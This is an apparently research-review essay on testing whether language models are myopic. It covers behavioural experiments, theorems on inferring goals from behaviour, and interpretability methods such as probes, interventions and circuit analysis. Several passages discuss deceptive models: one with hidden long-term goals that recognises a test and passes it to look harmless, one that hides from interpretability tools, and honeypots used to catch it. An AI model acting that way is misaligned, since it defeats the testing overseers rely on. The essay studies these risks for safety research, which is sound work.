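The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the record is under each account. If the two predictors agree on every context, the ratio is 1 for every possible record, so a researcher who started out thinking anticipation was twice as likely as the direct route will still think so after a million trials.

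Real mechanisms rarely match so perfectly, but a small difference helps less than one might expect. Suppose the anticipating predictor chooses the right article 95 per cent of the time and the direct one 94 per cent. If a model gets 100 articles right in a row, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.94}\right)^{100} \approx 2.9$$

Starting from even odds, a perfect run of 100 trials raises the probability of anticipation to only 74 per cent, and even the better predictor has less than a 1 per cent chance of such a run. Its typical score is 95 right and 5 wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 in favour of anticipation. At that rate, the researcher would need about 3,200 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1.

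Even then, she would have compared only two particular predictors. Someone who favours the direct route can reply that a slightly better version of it would also be right 95 per cent of the time.

### A machine that looks up its conversations

Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

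Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines that a team of programmers has listed all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps writing the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the listed conversations that begin with all three sentences typed so far, and repeats the process.

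The machine always answers sensibly, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it.

A predictor could be a table that lists every possible context with the probabilities for the next token, all copied from a model that anticipates later words. The table would match the model's output everywhere without representing anything about later words. An agent with long-term goals could also give exactly the same outputs because it expects its developers to modify it if it gives any others. So we could know what a system would output in every context and still not know whether it anticipates later words or what it values.

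### Goals that fit any behaviour

Xu and Hubinger mention in *Open Problems with Myopia* that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. One such function assigns, at each step, a value of 1 to the action the agent took and 0 to every other action. An agent with this function that cared only about the present step would have taken the same actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) develop the same idea into a set of theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because behaviour depends on two unknowns, a person's goals and how the person pursues them. A man who never saves money may be unable to think past the end of the month, or he may plan carefully and care little about his old age.

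Armstrong and Mindermann call a person's goals a *reward function* *R* and the method of pursuing them a *planner* *p*. A *policy* π specifies the action π(*s*) that the person takes in each situation *s*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so any pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π is an explanation of the behaviour.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and always output π. More relevant to myopia is the *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It also fits every policy if the reward function is

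$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This also applies to text generation, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. However far-sighted a model's writing looks, a planner that optimises only for the next token could have produced it.

Xu and Hubinger's button, which gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode, shows how many explanations one action allows. Suppose an agent refrains from pressing it:

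| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Points in this episode and the next | It takes the action with the higher total, and 0 is more than 1 − 10 |
| Refraining (worth 1, with pressing worth 0) | It takes the action worth most right now |
| Nothing | It refrains whatever its values are |
| Pressing (worth 0, with refraining worth −1) | It takes the action worth least right now |

More observation would not help, because the theorems already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

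The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and find that it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Any explanation (*p*, *R*) contains enough information to compute the policy. From the policy, a few more lines of code produce the greedy explanation. So for some small constant *c*,

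$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where *p*_g is the greedy planner. The greedy explanation is therefore always among the simplest, at least in any programming language that can express these few steps briefly. A similar argument shows that a sensible explanation is about as simple as one in which the person wants the exact opposite but plans in a reversed way, so that the behaviour comes out the same.

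Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that behaviour cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. Scientists can make them too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred people's preferences and short-sighted planning together by specifying in advance which planning errors were possible.

These theorems limit what an observer can conclude from behaviour, but they do not make every goal equally likely in a trained network. The function *R*_π only restates the behaviour as a goal, whereas a learned objective is something the system itself represents and pursues. Training may be far more likely to produce some objectives than others, so knowing how a network was trained can narrow the possibilities. But as Carlsmith's coin example showed, a short-term and a long-term goal may both remain equally consistent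 with the training.

### Testing whether models avoid toxic answers

In 2022, Murphy and Megan tested real language models with the random-choice prompts mentioned earlier. In a simplified version, answer A is a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and answer B is a polite offer of help. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token.

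The letters themselves are harmless, so Murphy and Megan reasoned that a model would avoid "A" only if it anticipated having to write the abuse afterwards. They used 1,088 test prompts, with many different answers in different orders. Another 1,122 control prompts offered either two toxic answers or two helpful ones, to check for any preference for a letter or a position.

The researchers compared four base GPT-3 models (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci) with their InstructGPT versions, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The base models showed almost no preference on average. All the InstructGPT models except Curie's clearly preferred the letter of the helpful answer. On the control prompts, all four InstructGPT models had preferences close to zero, with a slight negative bias that the researchers could not explain.

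The effect looks real, although Murphy and Megan warn that their error bars are probably too narrow. The prompts came from combining about 32 sets of answers with about 25 templates, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent prompts would.

#### Why they withdrew their first reading

Murphy and Megan at first took this bias, which they called steering, as a sign of non-myopia, but later realised that a myopic model could show it too. Further training might teach a model to treat tokens near toxic text as bad. The letter "A" is next to the toxic text in the prompt, so such a model would avoid that letter without representing anything it might write later.

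This is the same difficulty as with the two predictors of "an". One mechanism reaches the output by way of the later text, and the other goes straight from the context to the output. Murphy and Megan wrote that they could not tell which mechanism the models used without sophisticated tools for analysing the models' internal workings.

There was also a problem with the premise. They had expected non-myopia because they thought OpenAI had trained these models by reinforcement learning on whole answers. OpenAI then clarified that it had trained most of them to imitate two kinds of text, namely answers written by people and model answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7. (The method used for Ada was unclear.)

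This method does not completely remove the incentive that interested Murphy and Megan. Keeping only top-rated answers resembles reinforcement learning with a score of 1 for those answers and 0 for all others. A letter that led to a paragraph of abuse would rarely be kept, so early tokens still get some credit for what follows them. But this selection could equally well have produced a simple habit of avoiding letters that appear next to abuse.

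### Making the model repeat its answer

Murphy and Megan designed a second experiment to separate the two explanations. In the first experiment, a model could answer with a single letter and stop, so choosing "A" did not commit it to writing anything offensive. The second would compare prompts that allow a one-letter answer with prompts that imply the model must repeat the whole answer.

In their example of the second type, the speaker has to say the abusive sentence if a coin comes up tails and the polite one if it comes up heads. The prompt ends just before the result. "Tails" is as harmless as "A", but a model that writes it will probably have to write the abusive sentence next.

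If a model avoids the toxic option more strongly when it expects to repeat that option, Murphy and Megan would count that as evidence of non-myopia. If the bias is the same for both types of prompt, they would conclude that the model is probably myopic. They also planned to examine longer completions to see whether the models actually repeated the answers. As of April 2025, their post still listed the experiment as in progress and reported no results.

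The comparison would improve on the first test because the abuse appears beside the neutral token in both types of prompt, so an association with nearby toxic text should affect both about equally. But a larger bias when the model has to repeat the sentence would still have other explanations. Suppose a model prefers the harmless option 60 per cent of the time when it only has to answer with a letter and 75 per cent when it has to repeat the sentence. People are probably also more reluctant to say an insult aloud than to tick a box beside it, so a model that only predicts what a polite speaker would do next could show the same difference without giving up any accuracy on the present token.

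The coin partly guards against this, since politeness doesn't affect how a real coin lands. But in a story the author decides how the coin lands, and may choose heads to avoid printing the abuse.

An equal bias would also be ambiguous, because a model that looks ahead might predict that it will repeat the sentence even when a letter would be enough, and so avoid the abuse just as strongly in both cases.

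### Rare tokens followed by easy text

Base models need a different test, because their training gives them no particular reason to avoid abuse. If they steer at all, they should steer towards text that is easy to predict. Murphy and Megan suggest looking for a token that is rare in the training data but leads to very predictable text whenever it occurs.

In their example, the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. An ordinary English word follows it 9,999 times. Once, it is followed by the symbols "~!@" and then by a long string of the letter "a". The test is to give the model "this" and see what it writes. A myopic model should write a common English continuation, while a steering model might write "~!@" because every prediction after that is trivial. (Murphy and Megan put the true probability of the symbols at 0.1 per cent, but one case in 10,000 is 0.01 per cent.)

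A system that chose its text to minimise total loss would have a strong incentive to write the symbols, as a rough calculation shows. Writing them adds −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2 nats, of loss, and the next 30 tokens then add almost none. At the 3.28 nats per token that Wu and colleagues measured for a small GPT-2 model, 30 tokens of ordinary text would add about 98 nats. Writing the symbols would therefore reduce the system's total loss by nearly 90 nats, even though that continuation is almost never correct.

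Researchers can read the probability of "~!@" directly from the model, so they don't need to wait for a one-in-10,000 event. A raised probability would not prove steering, because models also misjudge rare tokens for reasons unrelated to steering. A better test would also include equally rare tokens that lead to hard-to-predict text. Steering should raise the probability only of the tokens that lead to predictable text, whereas a general error about rare tokens should affect both groups.

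Murphy and Megan mention the test only as an idea and note that it would require searching an enormous training set for suitable tokens. They would be surprised if GPT-3 failed it. They still think strong evidence would be valuable, because people may propose models trained only on prediction as a safer alternative to those trained on whole answers.

A model that passed the test could still have goals beyond the current token. It might have learned that training texts are fixed and treat the test as another fixed text, in which case writing "~!@" would not advance those goals.

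### The prisoner's dilemma for language models

Krueger proposed another test in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. It would give language models the dilemma from his earlier experiments, in which an agent plays against its past and future selves.

He expected prediction training to produce a consequence-blind model, but saw several ways it might not. The model might learn an objective of its own. It might follow *functional decision theory*, a rule under which an agent chooses as if deciding for every system that reasons as it does, including its past self. Or it might imitate the far-sighted people in its training text.

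The main practical difficulty in testing a language model is telling it what it is supposed to achieve. Krueger designed the original test for learning algorithms, which receive a reward and adapt to it, but once trained, a language model receives only text. He considers two solutions.

One option is to explain the game in a prompt. If the model then cooperates, the result is hard to interpret and may depend heavily on the wording. Another is to train the model further on the game, using reinforcement learning in which each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. Krueger would regard cooperation after such training as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign". He would advise against deploying the model and take extreme precautions even when testing it.

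That conclusion depends on the method of further training. Some of Krueger's Q-learners kept cooperating even though they stored only one value estimate per action. If a language model cooperated after similar training, the method could be the cause. To attribute the cooperation to the model, researchers would have to show that simple learners defect when trained the same way.

#### The model may be imitating someone

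One reader thought a central obstacle to testing language models this way was that they may be imitating people. A model that cooperates with its future self may be predicting what a sensible person would do in the game. The far-sighted goals would then belong to the person it imitates.

The reader thought that no method yet existed for separating a model's own behaviour from that of the characters it simulates, but suggested that a behaviour might belong to the model if it appeared across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. This test would help less with cooperation than with unusual behaviour, because people of all kinds make small sacrifices for their own future, and a model would learn that from almost any collection of human text.

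Another suggestion was to test models on material so unlike their training text that simple imitation would not help them, for instance by writing it in a carefully constructed invented language. Researchers would also need to confirm that the material was unfamiliar. However, a model may not understand the game in such a language, and researchers cannot infer a confused model's goals from its choices.

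#### The model may recognise the test

Krueger raised the opposite concern, that a system with harmful goals might realise researchers are testing it and defect to look harmless. The original paper is probably in the training data, and the game is so simple that even a moderately aware system might recognise it. He therefore aimed to catch a dangerous system before it is capable enough to notice the test. He also suggested more complicated environments, which begin to resemble a honeypot, a situation set up to tempt a system into misbehaving when it thinks nobody is watching.

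Suppose a myopic model passes every test, while a model with hidden long-term goals passes only the tests it recognises as tests. If the second model recognises a fraction *r* of them, the myopic model is 1/*r* times as likely to pass a given test. When *r* is 0.9, that ratio is about 1.1, so a single pass is only weak evidence of myopia.

Ten passes would raise it to 2.9 if the model had an independent chance of failing to detect each test. But tests from the same researchers tend to look alike, and if the model detects either all ten or none, ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

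A model may fail a test for the innocent reason that it is imitating human text, or pass for the worrying reason that it has recognised the test. Making a test more realistic reduces the risk of recognition, but it also makes the situation more like those in human text, where imitation is easiest. The invented language has the reverse problem, since it is unlike anything in ordinary use, so a capable model could easily guess that it is a test.

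Murphy and Megan also raise the possibility that a model is myopic in some contexts but not others. Its answers in a dilemma about points might then be weak evidence of how it writes a business plan.

### What behaviour can rule out

Behavioural evidence still has some value. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a stricter view, which it attributes to several critics of behavioural tests. Because people readily see minds in machines, these critics do not count good performance as evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it.

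Rushing shows that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose the ability in question is using the coming noun to choose an article, and the theoretical reason is that an inspection of the model finds features for that noun. A researcher might hold these views about how likely the ability is:

| | Inspection finds noun features | Inspection finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses articles well | 90% | 30% |
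| Model chooses articles badly | 60% | 10% |

In both columns, good performance makes the ability more likely, as it should once the researcher knows the result of the inspection. But under the rule, performance alone is not evidence for or against the ability, so before any inspection the ability must be equally likely in good and bad models. Suppose that probability is 45 per cent. Then 25 per cent of good models must fall in the first column, because 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45, and 70 per cent of bad models must fall there, because 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. The researcher would have to believe that noun features are far more common in models that choose articles badly.

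Rushing proves that the same reversal follows whenever the rule holds in this form. He recommends weighing behaviour by the best available accounts of how a system might produce it, and revising those accounts when the behaviour is unexpected. With this approach, behaviour can still serve as evidence in general, but it cannot favour one of two accounts that predict the same behaviour, since the likelihood ratio is still 1.

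Behaviour is most useful as evidence against specific hypotheses. For example, a table of which word follows which cannot explain why a model makes different predictions after the same word in different sentences. The smallest Qwen-3 models, which always wrote "a", cannot have been using the coming noun to choose the article in those sentences, whatever they represented internally. If a base model consistently assigned too much probability to rare tokens that lead to text that is easy to predict, but the right probability to other rare tokens, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it never steers.

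#### New cases

Well-chosen prompts can also test an explanation that fits all the familiar cases. Suppose a prompt defines an invented word, "orvist", as a person who repairs kites, and ends with "Ana repairs kites, so she is". No training text could have taught a model to predict "an" directly from the mention of kites. If the model gives "an" a high probability, the simple version of the direct-predictor explanation is wrong.

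Its defender could propose a better version that finds the matching definition and checks whether the defined word begins with a vowel. But retrieving part of the coming noun to choose the article is already a form of anticipation, so little of the original dispute remains.

Harder tests don't resolve disagreements about a model's goals. An agent that predicts accurately to serve some later aim can solve the orvist problem as well as one that wants only to predict accurately. Both would use the same abilities, and they differ only in their motives, which such a test doesn't measure.

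#### Limits on memory and computation

Knowing a model's size can rule out some mechanisms that would otherwise explain its behaviour. Block's machine is the clearest case. He considers the objection that an hour of conversation might need about 100 sentences, each with perhaps 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

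That reply is enough for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but a claim about an actual language model has to take the model's size into account. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10³⁰⁰ contexts of 64 tokens. A model with a trillion parameters could not store a separate answer for each, so it must compute most of its predictions.

This rules out a table for all text, but a model could still have one for a single test. Even a small model could easily store Hanna and Ameisen's 458 descriptions of professions and objects. These professions and objects are also common in ordinary text, so a model could have learned many direct associations between descriptions and articles. Block similarly suggests that a smaller list of conversations combined with a few tricks might do as well as most people.

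Limits on computation can rule out some explanations that involve elaborate planning. For example, a transformer with 12 layers cannot work through hundreds of dependent strategic steps before each word unless it writes some of them down. But these limits do not rule out a long-term goal that needs little computation, or a strategy that training has reduced to a few simple rules.

Arguments like these already go beyond behaviour. Block considers a proposal to save the behavioural definition of intelligence by requiring that a system not rely on a search that grows exponentially. He answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns how the system works inside. A researcher also goes beyond behaviour when she rejects the table because the network is too small, or the long deliberation because it has too few layers. She learned the network's size and number of layers from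 its design, and could not have learned them from any list of its outputs.

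## What examining the internals can establish

A researcher with access to a network can record its hidden states, change one and observe the effect on the output, or train the network again under different rules. These methods can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs, but each method supports only one kind of conclusion.

### What a probe shows

If a probe can predict a later word from a hidden state, the hidden state contains information about that word. But the probe may be making part of the inference itself. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the hidden state surely carries some trace of the words "financial records". A probe trained on enough examples could learn that these words go with "accountant" and predict the noun correctly even if the model had not yet inferred it.

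Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. This is a *control task*. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label belongs to which word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

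| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network can learn almost any labelling, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse a result. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). For the "accountant" example, a control task could pair each description with a random profession. If a probe learned to pair "financial records" with "plumber" just as easily as with "accountant", its success with "accountant" would be poor evidence that the model had inferred the noun.

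*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word like "love" the same label, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the task it is meant to control for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method reached 74 per cent on random labels. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still common, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline.

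A different control is to probe a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe of BERT, a language model, could predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, even when the model's parameters were set at random. Evidence of anticipation should therefore be clearly stronger in a trained network than in a randomised copy.

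A probe that passes both checks still shows only that the information is present. In *ParaScopes* (2025), Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues deliberately define planning as no more than this. A model plans at the scale of a paragraph, for example, if researchers can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it. By that definition, the program that prints even numbers also plans. Ma and Rui avoid this problem by using two terms. They call a hidden state "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere, and a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it changes the rhyme.

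### What an intervention shows

If changing a hidden state changes the output, the model was using something in that state, but not necessarily the information the researcher had in mind.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small Qwen3 model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting twelve chosen *neurons* (single numbers inside a layer) to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because these neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The preference therefore depended on a nearly constant signal, and the experiment gave no evidence that this signal contained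 knowledge about particular capitals.

Replacing internal values with those from another example is therefore more informative than setting them to zero. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped noun features between Chinese sentences, the models sometimes chose the measure word for the new noun. A general disruption would not explain why the measure word matched that noun.

An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that a model does not anticipate later tokens. Ma and Rui replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and saw no measurable change in the rhyme. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word also did almost nothing, but replacing the top five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of continuations. Replacing the entire hidden state at the best layer changed it in 63 per cent. Networks can also have backup pathways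 that take over when a researcher disables the main one.

Finding a representation does not establish its purpose. The "rabbit" features in the couplet, for example, could serve either prediction or steering.

### What blocking gradients shows

Training with blocked gradients estimates the myopia gap, which measures how much an architecture gains from pre-caching on a certain kind of text, not what one finished model does. The local myopia bonus describes a finished model, but it doesn't explain why that model gives up accuracy on its current prediction. The reason could be limited capacity, as in Oesterheld's toy model, so neither measure can show whether a model is value-myopic or consequence-blind.

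Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could also train a model with blocked gradients from the start, instead of using the method to look for pre-caching in a finished model. Such a model might be easier to understand, because training would direct all the computation at each position towards the next token. Developers could also switch to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens, or near the end of a text, where there are few later tokens to prepare for.

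This would remove the training signal for pre-caching, but it would not prevent circuit sharing or a long-term goal that leads to the same predictions as a short-term one.

### More than one explanation of the same network

Even if probes and interventions both support the account in which a model infers "accountant" and then chooses "an", a different account of the same computation might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network runs, ever single out one explanation.

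They used networks small enough to check a very large number of candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

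Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested both:

- **Location first.** They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, which was possible in about 536 ways per circuit on average. This gives more than 45,000 explanations.
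- **Algorithm first.** They chose an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do many things with the same parameters, so they may have fewer explanations than their size would suggest, but nobody can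 count all the explanations of a network that large.

Another weakness of the second method is that it needs a translation between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a perfect match with language models whose parameters were still random. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but a network may not store all its information in linear form. As with Hewitt and Liang's probes, a more powerful tool succeeds more often, but its success is weaker evidence about the network.

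#### Replies to the problem

One reply is that explanations can point to different parts of a model and still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the text, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also trained small transformers that used two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

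Yavuz found overlapping roles of this kind among individual neurons. He gave three small models questions that require two facts. The answer to one was Scar, but reaching it required first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. He then replaced the values of twelve neurons with their values from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this example, in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to change the preference.

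These results make different locations less worrying. They help less with the XOR network, where different algorithms also matched.

Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends this view and recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model, with a stated purpose and an estimate of its uncertainty. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing between rival explanations by virtues such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between them, since using one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from its rival. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem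 to disappear in larger networks should show why.

Researchers can answer a question about myopia without settling on a single explanation, as long as the surviving explanations agree about the property in question. Two accounts can place the "accountant" features in different layers and still agree that the model anticipates, but they conflict with an account in which those features promote "an" only because they happen to resemble the output code for "an". To decide between these conflicting accounts, researchers need an intervention whose result would differ depending on which is right. Hanna and Ameisen performed one by boosting the noun features while holding all the others fixed.

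### Proposals to verify myopia during training

Hubinger thought that without a better understanding of which systems training tends to favour, developers would find it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce myopic systems by rewarding myopic behaviour. Krueger's experiments illustrate the problem, because learners with a myopic loss still came to exploit their influence on later data. Hubinger preferred *mechanistic incentives*, in which an overseer examines how the model reasons and training penalises the wrong kind of reasoning. This would require the overseer to know what myopia looks like inside a network.

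He preferred per-step myopia to per-episode myopia, which he thought was harder to verify. This preference affects which safety schemes can use such a check. In debate, where two models argue before a judge, each model must plan within the debate but should not care about later debates. An inspector would therefore have to find where the model's planning stops, which is harder than checking for per-step myopia.

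Anticipation makes the step-by-step check harder. An inspector who looked for any multi-step reasoning would reject the chess predictor, even though it might reason ahead only to make its present prediction accurate. The inspector would therefore have to determine the purpose of the reasoning.

Hubinger (2022) placed such checks within a larger programme in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which divides the problem into eight levels:

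| | Understand the trained model | Understand how training produced it | Train against the tool without fooling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain some of its parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Establish whether a property exists anywhere in it | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Do the same when the model is trying to hide | (as hard as 7) | 7 | 8 |

Level 1 is enough to find an example of planning. To verify myopia, a researcher has to show that no part of the model plans in the forbidden way, which requires at least level 4. Using the result in training requires level 6. If a tool detects that a model has the goal of getting gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer detects that goal, the model may have lost the goal or only become harder to interpret.

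Myopia becomes relevant at level 6 because Hubinger did not expect tools to work reliably on a model that is already deceptive. He suggested checking for a *precursor*, something a model must have before it can deceive. A long planning horizon is one candidate. If developers could keep the horizon short throughout training, they might never need levels 7 and 8. This works only if deception requires a long horizon. Hubinger notes that it may not, since a short-sighted model might cooperate with later versions of itself, as in the button example.

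Research on language models up to 2026 has contributed mainly to the first two levels. Studies of rhymes and grammatical articles explain how particular representations affect particular words. Rofin and colleagues' division of the gradient helps explain why training produced certain features. None of these researchers tried to show that a whole model lacks long-range planning or trained a model against a planning detector.

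Doubts about whether an explanation is unique also matter more when someone's safety depends on it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from Méloux and colleagues' result and examines the consequences when people file an explanation as evidence rather than publish it. It argues that evidence from circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis. A certificate of myopia based on circuits would face the same objection.

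### Finding a plan and finding a preference

A model that represents "Royce" before it writes "Rolls" has something like a plan. It has a preference about the future only if it gives "Rolls" extra probability *because* the next word will be easy to predict. A simple formula separates the two. Let *p̂*(*x*) be the model's internal estimate that token *x* comes next in the true text, and let *L*(*x*) be the later loss it expects if *x* does. Its output might then be

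$$p_{\text{out}}(x) \;\propto\; \hat p(x)\, e^{-\lambda L(x)}$$

If λ is 0, the model outputs its unadjusted estimate. Suppose that estimate is 2 per cent for "Rolls", and the expected later loss is 0.1 nats after "Rolls" and 3 nats after anything else. With λ at 0.5, the output probability of "Rolls" rises to about 8 per cent.

A probe might find "Royce", or even *L*, in a model whose λ is 0. Boosting "Royce" would not measure λ either, because it would also raise the honest estimate for "Rolls". A researcher would have to change the expected later loss without changing the estimate, and check whether the output changed. That requires finding separate representations of the loss and the estimate, which none of the planning studies attempted.

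Even a λ of 0 would not establish what the model values, since the model might refrain from steering only because it believes the text is fixed. The researcher would also have to change whatever represents that belief, if the model has one, and repeat the test. The table applies this reasoning to each sense of myopia. It includes the absence of pre-caching because researchers often call that myopia too.

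| Sense of myopia | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Has anyone found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | No representation of a later word affects the present output, even where it would help | Changing a representation of a later word changes the present output to match | Against: yes, for articles in the larger Qwen-3 models (Hanna and Ameisen). For: only on narrow tasks, such as the smallest models' constant "a" |
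| No pre-caching | Later losses have not shaped any earlier computation that the present prediction doesn't need | A feature exists because of later losses and does not help the present prediction | Against: yes, in small models on artificial tasks (Wu and colleagues) and Othello (Rofin and colleagues). For: no, since a small myopia gap is not enough |
| Value myopia | The model represents an objective that covers only the present prediction, and this objective controls its output | The model represents later accuracy as something to pursue, and makes a present prediction worse to improve it | Neither, in the studies of planning and pre-caching. Giving up accuracy for lack of capacity does not count |
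| Consequence-blindness | The model represents what its output will cause, but changing that representation leaves the output the same | Changing that representation changes the output, with the model's estimate of the true text held fixed | Neither, in those studies. Krueger and colleagues saw simple learners act on such incentives, but judged them by behaviour |
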